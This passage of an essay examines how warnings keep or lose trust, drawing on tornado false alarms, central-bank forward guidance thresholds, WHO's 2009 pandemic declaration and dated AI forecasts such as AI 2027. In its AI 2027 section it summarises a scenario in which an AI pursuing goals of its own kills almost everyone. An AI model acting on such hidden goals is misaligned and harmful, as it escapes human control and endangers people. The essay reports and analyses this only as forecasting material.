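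Researchers and the public also mean different things by "false alarm". The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen, such as a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning that had no good basis, and some of them said "they lied to us". A near miss of the first kind could confirm that the forecasters know what they are doing. Hurricanes Bertha and Fran were near misses for South Carolina, whose residents got strong winds and could see on television what had happened in the neighboring state.

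Groundless alarms seem to do much more damage than near misses. Carnation, a small town in Washington State, had repeated false alarms from the system that warns of a dam failure. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up", according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew waiting was probably wrong. Carnation is only one town, but it shows the cry wolf effect as clearly as any case in the tornado research. If near misses and groundless alarms have such different effects, a ratio that counts them together will predict behavior poorly.

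### Does stating a probability protect trust?

Experiments on stating probabilities agree with one another more than the studies of false alarms do. LeClerc and Joslyn gave some students the probability of freezing along with the aid's advice. At the 20% threshold, these students followed the advice more and made better decisions than students who got only the advice. Their expected cost was $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for the advice-only group and $920 for the best possible strategy. Stating the probability therefore closed nearly half of the gap between advice alone and the best strategy, and it helped more than reducing false alarms did. It had a smaller effect on trust, which rose from an average of 2.5 to 2.7 on a six-point scale across all four thresholds.

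Other experiments also found benefits in giving probabilities. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports on a similar game in which probabilities persuaded more people to take the protective action than flat recommendations did. False alarms did more damage to the flat recommendations, which sounded certain. Combining a recommendation with a probability kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the probabilities had led to the recommendation was not an effective substitute for giving the numbers. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared the Weather Service's current warning, a plain outline on a map, with five versions that showed probabilities. People trusted the probabilistic versions more and understood the danger better, although color-coding confused some of them.

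A low probability can also discourage people from acting when they should. In an earlier version of the salting game, the penalty was $6,000, so students should have salted at any probability of 17% or more. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who knew the probability salted less often than those who had seen only a temperature forecast. They apparently thought a chance of about one in five was too small to justify spending money on salt. Warnings of catastrophe often involve probabilities this low or lower, with far greater losses if nobody acts. People who give only the probability may keep their audience's trust but fail to persuade them to act, so there is good reason to include a recommendation too.

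### Does a missed event cost more than a false alarm?

In theory, a missed event should lower trust more than a false alarm. In the earlier Bayesian example, the audience starts at 50% trust, and if the source is unreliable, the event happens 5% of the time whether or not the source warns. Suppose that a reliable source's warnings come true a quarter of the time, roughly as tornado warnings do, and that the event happens only 1% of the time when it doesn't warn. One false alarm should then lower trust from 50% to 44%. One missed event should lower it to 17%, about as much as seven false alarms in a row. The 1% is invented, but any reliable source that warns at low probabilities should have many false alarms and very few missed events.

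It is much less clear whether audiences reason like this. Ripberger and colleagues found that perceived false alarms and perceived misses were both related to lower trust, but that doesn't establish which matters more. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the amount of advance warning had roughly equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. If they are right, the Weather Service's apparent shift in 2012 should have made little difference to the number of deaths. Their comparison also combines two kinds of harm, since a missed tornado can kill people who had no chance to take shelter, apart from any effect on their neighbors' trust.

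In the salting game, too, people's stated trust was a bad guide to whether they would act on the advice. The aid with the 40% threshold missed 11 freezes, and students who had it rated their trust about as highly as students with the 30% aid did. But they followed its advice no more closely than students without an aid would have done by chance, so it had no overall influence on them. They were probably right to ignore it, because salting only at 40% was a poor strategy.

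Real missed events are also seldom clear-cut. On 7 August 2023 a tornado struck Knox County, Tennessee, without a tornado warning and displaced about 400 people. Almost three hours earlier, forecasters had issued a tornado watch, meaning that conditions could produce a tornado, and they followed it with several severe thunderstorm warnings (Ellis, Corey and colleagues, 2026, *Tornadoes Without Warning*). Residents could reasonably disagree about whether the forecasters had missed the tornado. Ellis and colleagues surveyed 287 residents, mainly about which alerts they had received and what they did in response. To measure how a missed event affects trust, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after one, and compare them with people who had just had a false alarm.

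### Warnings about something that has never happened

Even at a false alarm ratio of 75%, one tornado warning in four comes true, which reminds people why they should listen. People warned of an unprecedented catastrophe have never seen such a warning come true. The public's patience with the Weather Service is therefore weak evidence of how long people would listen to someone who had never been right about the main danger.

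The benefit of stating probabilities may not carry over either. Students in the salting game received accurate probabilities and saw the actual temperature after each of the 60 nights, so they could learn that the probabilities were worth using. Nobody can check a 20% chance of an AI takeover this way. The other explanation for the benefit is that a probability prepares people for the possibility that nothing will happen. This does not depend on repetition and could still apply, but no experiment has tested it on a single event that people wait years to see.

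Near misses are also harder to recognize when the kind of catastrophe is new. South Carolinians knew Fran was a real hurricane because it hit North Carolina. When a new kind of catastrophe fails to happen, people can disagree about whether they were lucky, someone prevented it, or there was never any danger, as they still do about the year-2000 bug. A forecaster will call it a near miss, and a skeptic will compare it to the false alarms in Carnation. Most of the audience will have no independent source to consult, whereas the residents Dow studied had the Weather Channel.

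Finally, some warnings require much more of people than others. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, so people may forgive many false alarms. Evacuating for a hurricane can take days and cost hundreds of dollars, and between 40 and 58% of the South Carolinians in Dow's study stayed at home despite an official order. A government that restricted AI development because of a warning would be asking companies and the public to give up far more, possibly for years. People would probably forgive fewer false alarms in that case, but the tornado studies cannot show how many.

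## Thresholds in central banking and pandemic alerts

Central banks often tell the public how long they expect to keep interest rates low, and the World Health Organization (WHO) announces when a new influenza virus has become a pandemic. Both have tied these statements to published conditions, so anyone can check what happened when the conditions were met. Interest-rate guidance is a useful comparison, even though it is not a warning of catastrophe, because the US Federal Reserve gave much the same audience much the same message, first with a series of dates and then with a condition.

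### From dates to an unemployment rate

By the end of 2008 the Federal Reserve had cut its main short-term interest rate almost to zero. It could still influence the cost of mortgages and business loans, because long-term rates depend on what lenders expect short-term rates to be. It therefore began telling people that rates would stay low, a practice economists call forward guidance. In its August *FOMC statement* (2011), the rate-setting committee said that rates would probably stay exceptionally low "at least through mid-2013". Three of its ten voting members dissented because they preferred the older, vaguer phrase "for an extended period".

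| Announcement | How long rates would stay near zero |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | At least through mid-2013 |
| January 2012 | At least through late 2014 |
| September 2012 | At least through mid-2015 |
| December 2012 | At least while unemployment stays above 6.5% and expected inflation stays at or below 2.5% |
| December 2013 | Until "well past" the time unemployment falls below 6.5% |
| March 2014 | For a "considerable time" after the bank stops buying bonds |

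The committee moved its date twice in 13 months. It never raised rates before a date it had named, so each date was accurate as a minimum. But the first date was about two and a half years too early as a guide to when rates would rise, since the first increase came only in December 2015. The economist Bernard Baumohl also thought the dates were "self-defeating", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*, because employers who knew that borrowing would stay cheap for years had no reason to hurry.

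In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the date with conditions. It expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, provided that it projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and that the public's longer-term inflation expectations stayed stable. The committee described this as consistent with its earlier date, so it presumably expected unemployment to reach 6.5% around mid-2015. People could now adjust their expectations whenever new unemployment figures came out, without waiting for the committee to announce another date.

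Unemployment fell faster than the committee had expected. In March 2014, when the rate was 6.7%, the Federal Reserve (2014) dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information instead. It added that its policy intentions had not changed. According to the committee's minutes, quoted in Fox Business' *Excerpt on policy from March 18-19 FOMC minutes*, it dropped the threshold because unemployment was nearing it. Unemployment fell below 6.5% the next month, about a year earlier than the old date had implied.

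In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014), Janet Yellen, who chaired the committee, defended the change. She said that when unemployment was above 6.5%, the committee could be sure the economy was far from full employment. Closer to its goal, she said, the committee needed to look at more than one number, and it had never thought unemployment alone described the labor market. She also said the threshold had been effective, but people now wanted to know what would happen after unemployment fell below it.

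Narayana Kocherlakota, head of the Minneapolis Fed, cast the only vote against the new guidance, and he had also voted against the first date in 2011. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014), he argued that the numerical threshold had been highly effective and that the committee could have chosen a lower one, such as 5.5%. He thought that without a number, people would be less certain about policy and have less reason to believe that the committee was determined to bring inflation back up to 2%. Yellen was right that the committee had to say more about what came next, but Kocherlakota's proposal would have done that too, and outsiders could have checked the new threshold. The move also seems to have surprised investors (Matthews, 2014, *The Fed doesn't care about the unemployment rate anymore*).

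### How markets reacted to dates and conditions

If investors believe a central bank's guidance, bond yields should react less to economic news, because the news is less likely to change interest rates. *Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) tested this across several countries and found that guidance generally made government bond yields react less to news, but that guidance naming a date in the near future made them react more.

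Their explanation is that investors learn from market prices as well as from the central bank, since prices combine what many people know. Precise official information about future rates can make those prices less informative, and investors may end up more uncertain overall. Jeffrey Campbell, the lead author of the 2012 paper on Delphic and Odyssean guidance, praised the international evidence in *Comment on "Can more public information raise uncertainty?"* (2019) but urged caution about the result on near dates. The Federal Reserve's dates were roughly two to three years away when it announced them, so the result may not apply to them.

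*Forward guidance at the zero lower bound* (2014), an earlier study of four central banks, reported that guidance seemed to make expectations about near-term rates less volatile. The effects of guidance on the level of those expectations, and on how markets responded to news, were less clear. Together, these studies are modest evidence that guidance works and weak evidence that conditions work better than dates. The Federal Reserve's switch from dates to conditions doesn't settle the question either, because the economy was recovering by then and the Fed had already given investors three dates.

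The theoretical argument for conditions is stronger. A central bank that promises low rates until a certain date will be tempted to break its promise if the economy recovers early. If the promise instead lasts until unemployment falls to a set level, the bank can raise rates once the recovery has brought unemployment down that far. In the model in *Threshold-based forward guidance*, policymakers therefore have little incentive to break a promise tied to a threshold, unlike one tied to a date.

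AI companies' if-then commitments lack this advantage because they require a company to restrain itself when its model reaches the trigger, whereas reaching the threshold frees a central bank to act.

### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

In August 2013, the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, said it intended not to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen from 7.8% to 7%. In *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), the Bank's rate-setting committee explained that it preferred a condition to a date because people needed to understand how it would respond to the economy. The committee called 7% a "threshold" rather than a "trigger", meaning that it would reconsider rates at that point but not automatically raise them.

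The committee also listed three "knockouts", any of which would cancel the guidance early. The first was a forecast that inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months. The others were a loss of public confidence that inflation would stay under control in the medium term, and a threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain by other means.

In the Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013), the committee judged that unemployment was as likely to reach 7% before the end of its forecast period, in the summer of 2016, as after it. By November it had brought its estimate forward by 18 months, according to City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*. Unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014, after about six months rather than the roughly three years the Bank had first expected. The guidance then ceased to apply, as the Bank of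 England (2014) confirmed that May.

The economy grew faster than the Bank of England had expected, but the main surprise was unexpectedly weak productivity. The Bank had assumed that companies would meet some of the new demand by getting more output from their existing workers. Instead, they hired, and almost half a million more people were in work within about six months. In the Bank's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), the committee judged that the economy still had unused capacity worth 1 to 1.5% of national output. About half of this was unemployment above its sustainable level, and most of the rest was people with jobs who wanted longer hours, whom the unemployment rate does not count.

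The committee therefore published new guidance before unemployment reached 7%. It said it would use up the spare capacity over two to three years and raise rates only gradually, to well below the 5% that had been normal before the financial crisis. This gave people more information about future rates, but the condition had become much harder to check. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), the Bank's deputy governor, Charles Bean, warned of "a real danger of spurious precision" in estimating spare capacity. Economists have to calculate it by comparing actual output with a hypothetical level of output that nobody can observe.

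### What companies, households and investors made of it

The Bank published three surveys on how people had responded to the 7% guidance, all conducted before it announced the replacement. The survey firm Markit questioned 231 companies, the Bank's regional staff questioned 1,574, and the polling firm GfK NOP questioned 973 households.

| | Companies (Markit) | Companies (Bank staff) | Households |
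|---|---|---|---|
| Could identify the guidance from a list | About 75% | 90% | About 20% |
| Now expected rates to stay low for longer | 45% | 47% | 23% |
| Now expected rates to rise sooner | 14% | 19% | 13% |
| Felt more confident | 58% | 74% | 15% |
| Felt less confident | 3% | 1% | 16% |

The guidance seems to have reassured many companies, though the company surveys were voluntary and the Bank was assessing its own policy. Most households hadn't absorbed it, and 79% said it would not change what they did with their money. A condition that specialists find simple can therefore mean little to the public, even when it uses a familiar figure like the unemployment rate.

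Investors doubted the Bank's forecast from the start. They soon priced in a rate rise for mid-2015, although Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, had suggested that rates would not rise until at least 2016, according to Introducer Today's *Markets wrong to price in early base rate rise, Carney says*. Carney denied that his guidance was "dead on arrival" and argued that without it, investors would have expected an even earlier rise. Professional economists appear to have understood that rates would not automatically rise when unemployment reached 7%. When they moved their forecast for reaching that level forward by about 18 months, they moved their forecast for the first rate rise forward by only six months.

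The investors were right that unemployment would fall sooner than the Bank expected, but wrong about interest rates. The Bank kept its promise, and did not raise its rate until November 2017, more than three and a half years after unemployment had passed the threshold. Yet The Independent's *Mark Carney switches forward guidance rules* described Carney as "forced to overhaul" his main policy after six months. In June 2014 Pat McFadden, a member of parliament, compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend", according to the BBC's *MP likens Bank of England to 'unreliable boyfriend'*. McFadden was complaining about the Bank's changing hints on when rates would rise, so his remark wasn't about the threshold alone. But it shows that an institution can keep its promises and still get a reputation for unreliability if people remember its forecasts as promises.

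### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In 2009, WHO's influenza pandemic plan had six phases. Phase 5 meant a new virus was causing sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, a full pandemic, meant such outbreaks were also occurring in at least one country in another region. Neither definition depended on how ill people became. Much of the action attached to Phase 6 was also outside WHO's control, because some governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared that phase.

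The planners had mainly worried about H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. If a virus that deadly had started to spread easily, its severity would have been obvious. H1N1 swine flu, which appeared in Mexico and the United States in spring 2009, spread to several countries within days, but the vast majority of people who caught it did not need hospital care. WHO declared Phase 6 on 11 June 2009 and announced the end of the pandemic on 10 August 2010.

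Critics accused WHO of raising a false alarm, and some suggested it had done so to enrich vaccine makers. They also claimed that WHO had quietly removed severity from its definition of a pandemic. IP-Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010) reports that this claim concerned guidelines WHO updated in April 2009, just as the virus appeared, and that WHO denied it.

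A committee of outside experts, led by Harvey Fineberg, examined these charges in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). The committee was set up by WHO, but it held its main hearings in front of the media and could read internal documents. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. WHO had waited to declare Phase 6 until it had undeniable evidence of sustained spread in several regions.

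The committee concluded that WHO had brought much of the suspicion about its pandemic definition on itself. The official definition had depended only on spread, but a page on WHO's website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then changed some of its web pages to match the official definition, without telling anyone. To people who had read the old description, WHO seemed to be lowering the threshold so that it could declare a pandemic. WHO made the suspicion worse by keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over. Five of them, and another expert who advised them, had declared potential conflicts of interest, though WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone.

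The committee also rejected the charge that WHO had vastly exaggerated the danger, because critics were judging WHO on facts nobody had at the time. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. That August, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was about five times too high, which implies roughly 12,000 deaths. But 87% of the Americans who died were under 65, and for working-age adults the risk of death was 12 times that of an ordinary flu season. Governments had to order vaccines well before anyone could be sure how severe the pandemic would be.

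This is a good defense of WHO's decision to act, but not of how it communicated. Phase 6 was not strictly a false alarm, because the virus had spread as the definition required, but people who took "pandemic" to mean mass death still had reason to feel misled. The committee criticized WHO for never giving a consistent and understandable measure of severity, and for ending its regular press conferences after declaring Phase 6, when people most needed an explanation. It also called the six phases "needlessly complex", since there were more phases than distinct responses.

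The committee suggested three phases instead of six, and recommended that WHO keep defining a pandemic by spread but measure severity separately, practicing this in every flu season. In 2013 WHO adopted four phases, called interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It also separated these global phases from national decisions, so that each country would act on its own assessment of the risk. This made a single WHO announcement less likely to set off expensive responses everywhere, but also less informative about what anyone would do.

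It is hard to say how much the 2009 episode damaged WHO's credibility. The best test would be whether governments acted on its next alarm about a fast-spreading respiratory disease. WHO declared an international emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, and many governments did little for weeks. But they had many other reasons to hesitate, so their delay is only weak evidence that they were still discounting WHO's warnings because of 2009.

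### How a trigger can fail without a missed date

The Bank of England's 7% unemployment threshold failed because unemployment reached it sooner than forecast. Like the AI companies Karnofsky described, the Bank had to estimate when its condition would be met. It published that forecast with its uncertainty, but the press still reported 2016 as the expected date. When the condition was met in 2014, the Bank had to write new guidance in a hurry. This did little harm because the Bank had promised only to reassess its policy at 7%, not to have a safeguard ready that takes years to build.

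A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. WHO used spread as a sign of danger, but H1N1 spread widely without being very deadly. A far deadlier virus causing outbreaks in only one region would also not have qualified for Phase 6. The Bank used unemployment as a sign of spare capacity, but British unemployment fell while some spare capacity remained. Both measures were reasonable stand-ins as long as the usual relationships held.

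Both institutions had good reasons for choosing an imperfect measure. Statisticians publish the unemployment rate every month and seldom revise it much, whereas estimating spare capacity takes judgment. Laboratories can confirm that a virus has reached a new continent long before doctors know what share of patients it kills. People who write triggers often have to choose between what they can measure in time and what they care about.

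Adding a second measure helps only if it is independent of the first. The Bank's inflation knockout was meant to protect against misjudging how far unemployment could safely fall. But the Bank based its inflation forecast partly on its own estimate of that safe limit, so the same mistake could distort both measures. The Bank recognized this in 2013 and added outside measures of inflation expectations as a check.

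Finally, an institution can replace its own threshold just as it is about to be reached. Both central banks did this and gave respectable explanations, but a less honest institution would give one too. Suppose an audience has 50% trust in an institution, and that reliable institutions replace an approaching threshold 30% of the time and unreliable ones 60% of the time. With these invented figures, a replacement should lower trust to 33%, whereas openly breaking a promise lowered it to 12.5% in the earlier example. An institution that doesn't want to keep its promise therefore has good reason to rewrite it before the threshold is reached.

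The audience can check whether the new version is stricter or looser than the old one. Both central banks kept rates low for longer than their original thresholds required, so neither used the change to escape its promise. The audience should also ask whether outsiders can still check the new condition. Both banks did worse on this test, because they replaced a published number with their own judgment. The same questions apply to AI companies that rewrite their capability thresholds as their models approach them, and these companies deserve more suspicion if the new version permits something the old one ruled out.

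## AI 2027 and other dated AI forecasts

The best-known dated forecast about AI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that describes month by month how a company might build AI far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was already known for writing such scenarios. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had published one covering the years up to 2026. It included restrictions on chip exports, $100 million training runs and AI systems that reason step by step. Collier (2026) called his predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. But Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, notes in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024, when it did so in late 2022, and that he predicted a rise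 in AI propaganda that did not happen.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have changed their dates several times, both earlier and later, so this case can show how people react when forecasters revise a prediction. The year 2027 has not started yet, so there is no evidence from this case about how an audience reacts when a forecast fails.

### The scenario and its milestones

AI 2027 describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. In early 2027, AI takes over the company's programming. Each generation of AI then helps to build the next one faster. This process, called an intelligence explosion, leads to superintelligence around the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races ahead despite signs that its AI has goals of its own, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people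 keep control.

So 2027 is the date of an advance in AI. The catastrophe comes about three years later, and only in one of the endings.

Kokotajlo and several co-authors work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that now publishes regular forecasts of four milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
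| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | An AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group treats as artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| Superintelligence | An AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

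The first two definitions depend on what a company would choose in a situation it will probably never face. Outsiders can't observe that choice, so people could still disagree at the end of 2027 about whether a Superhuman AI Researcher existed.

### How the most likely year became a deadline

AI 2027 is set in that year because its authors thought AGI was more likely to arrive then than in any other year. The most likely year can differ from the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AGI will have arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

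Kokotajlo's median was also 2027 when he began the first draft in January 2024. By the time the scenario came out, his median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Alexander described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance that progress would be at least that fast. If progress is slower, readers who understood those odds should lose almost no trust in the authors, but anyone who thought they were certain about 2027 would have reason to stop trusting them altogether.

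Many people did think so, and AI 2027 is partly responsible, because it has the year in its title and dates events to the month. A note added to the scenario on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, explained that 2027 was its authors' most likely year and that their medians were later. The note was at least dated, whereas WHO had changed its description of a pandemic without telling anyone.

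That same month, Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, treated this as a retraction in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, writing that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now thought it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. But a median of 2030 means roughly even odds of AGI by then, so Marcus overstated how much they agreed.

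The press went further in January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The business magazine Inc opened *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) by claiming he had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. Inc and TechCentral.ie both gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

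This made the forecast look seven years late, but Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. The 2034 date seems to have come from the default settings of the group's online model, which used Lifland's estimates instead of Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Project also complained that several newspapers had compared the old forecast's most likely year with a different kind of figure from the new model.

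### Revisions in both directions

The group's record of its past medians goes back to 2018.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

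Both men moved their AGI dates much closer in the several years before 2025, and closer again in 2026. A skeptic who looked only at 2025 would see the familiar pattern of a predicted date being pushed back, because Kokotajlo thought AGI was about two and a half years away that January and about five years away twelve months later.

Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will revise next, because if they expected to postpone a date, they should postpone it immediately. Someone who only ever postpones is therefore suspect, but Kokotajlo and Lifland have also moved their dates earlier. Their revisions have been large, though, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single date, including the latest.

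In February 2026 the group estimated how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with its scenario (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). For example, they had expected the leading company's valuation to reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July after more data came in.

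The average combines very different results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, barely above the starting 72% and well short of the 85% AI 2027 had predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because AI 2027 had overestimated the speedup at the outset. This speedup matters more than revenue because the intelligence explosion in the story depends on it. The forecasters were also grading their own work, and their method affected the result. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of averaging by category, would have given 75% in February.

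At 65% of the original pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected it to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. In their view, the delay was a year or two, which is a small error for a forecast of this kind but enough to make the year in the title wrong.

By spring, the evidence pointed the other way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that AI systems had improved at long programming tasks faster than the three had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. By then, Kokotajlo's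 median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, and he gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026 the group announced that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. The main reason was METR's estimate that AI was substantially speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

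Besides using its main model, the group projected recent trends forward in several simpler ways, which gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But all of these methods use recent data from much the same few companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group now inferred. Either something quite unlikely had happened or the model was wrong, and the group had only preliminary ideas about why it might be wrong.

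The new forecast would also lose more trust if it proved wrong. If "probably" means 60%, and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, an audience's trust should fall from 50% to about 30% on the earlier assumptions. A miss by the original scenario would have lowered trust by only four percentage points.

AI 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so its dated forecast is conditional. Its authors also urged companies to slow down or pause, which would leave the forecast untested. If companies slow down slightly and the predicted event doesn't happen by the date given, the authors and their critics could argue about whether the slowdown was substantial. Defining a substantial slowdown now would help prevent this.

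Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the group had overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that would leave, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. This seems like the right way to use an uncertain date, and someone who planned this way would have had little to change when the forecasts moved.

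### Few catastrophe dates have expired

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 16 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Experts' timelines looked similar to those of non-experts and to those in predictions that had already failed.

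These people were mostly promising a capability, and many of them looked forward to it. The same is true of several more recent forecasts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Elon Musk's prediction of AGI by the end of 2026. Anthropic has forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. If these dates pass without AGI, the forecasts will add to the record of missed promises, but they won't be failed predictions of disaster.

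Forecasts of catastrophe with dates that have passed are much harder to find. One comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading voice on AI risk. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel documented that until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. The forecast was wrong, but Yudkowsky was only about 20 at the time and has since called his early writing obsolete. The forecast was also about nanotechnology, and he hoped then that AI would arrive first and prevent the disaster.

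In a second example, Musk wrote in November 2014 that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" with AI within five years, or ten at most. He added in the same online comment, which soon disappeared, that this was "not a case of crying wolf". Ten years passed without an AI catastrophe, but that doesn't show he was wrong, because he gave no probability for the risk and "seriously dangerous" could mean something much less than a catastrophe.

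The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge is a borderline case. In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which meant by 2023. The history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* notes that he also raised the possibility of the "physical extinction of the human race". But Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, and that date has not passed.

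Nobody seems to have searched for AI catastrophe forecasts as systematically as Rode and Fischbeck did for climate ones, so there may be others. Still, critics who say that AI warnings keep failing rarely cite a dated one. They more often mention the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, or OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the full release of its language model GPT-2. The letter gave no date for a disaster, and OpenAI presented its delay as a precaution against misuse such as fake news.

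The forecasters deserve only part of the credit for the lack of failures. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but he has refused for years to say when he expects it to arrive, so, like the prophet John Wroe, he has given no date that could prove wrong.

### The charge of crying wolf

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world didn't end. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus similarly worries that if people keep announcing AGI too early, nobody will listen when it does arrive. He still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, even if it has 10 to 20 years to do so.

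His larger complaint is almost the opposite, that officials believed the forecasts too readily. In his view, predictions of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. Some evidence supports this. JD Vance, the US vice president, had mentioned *AI 2027* publicly. When an interviewer asked him about a pause, Vance replied that he didn't know, and worried that if China did not pause too, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The LessWrong essay *se gyges response to AI 2027* quotes this exchange as evidence that the scenario had failed to persuade him. Vance may already have held this view about China, but a warning can reach a powerful audience and leave it more interested in winning a race than in slowing down.

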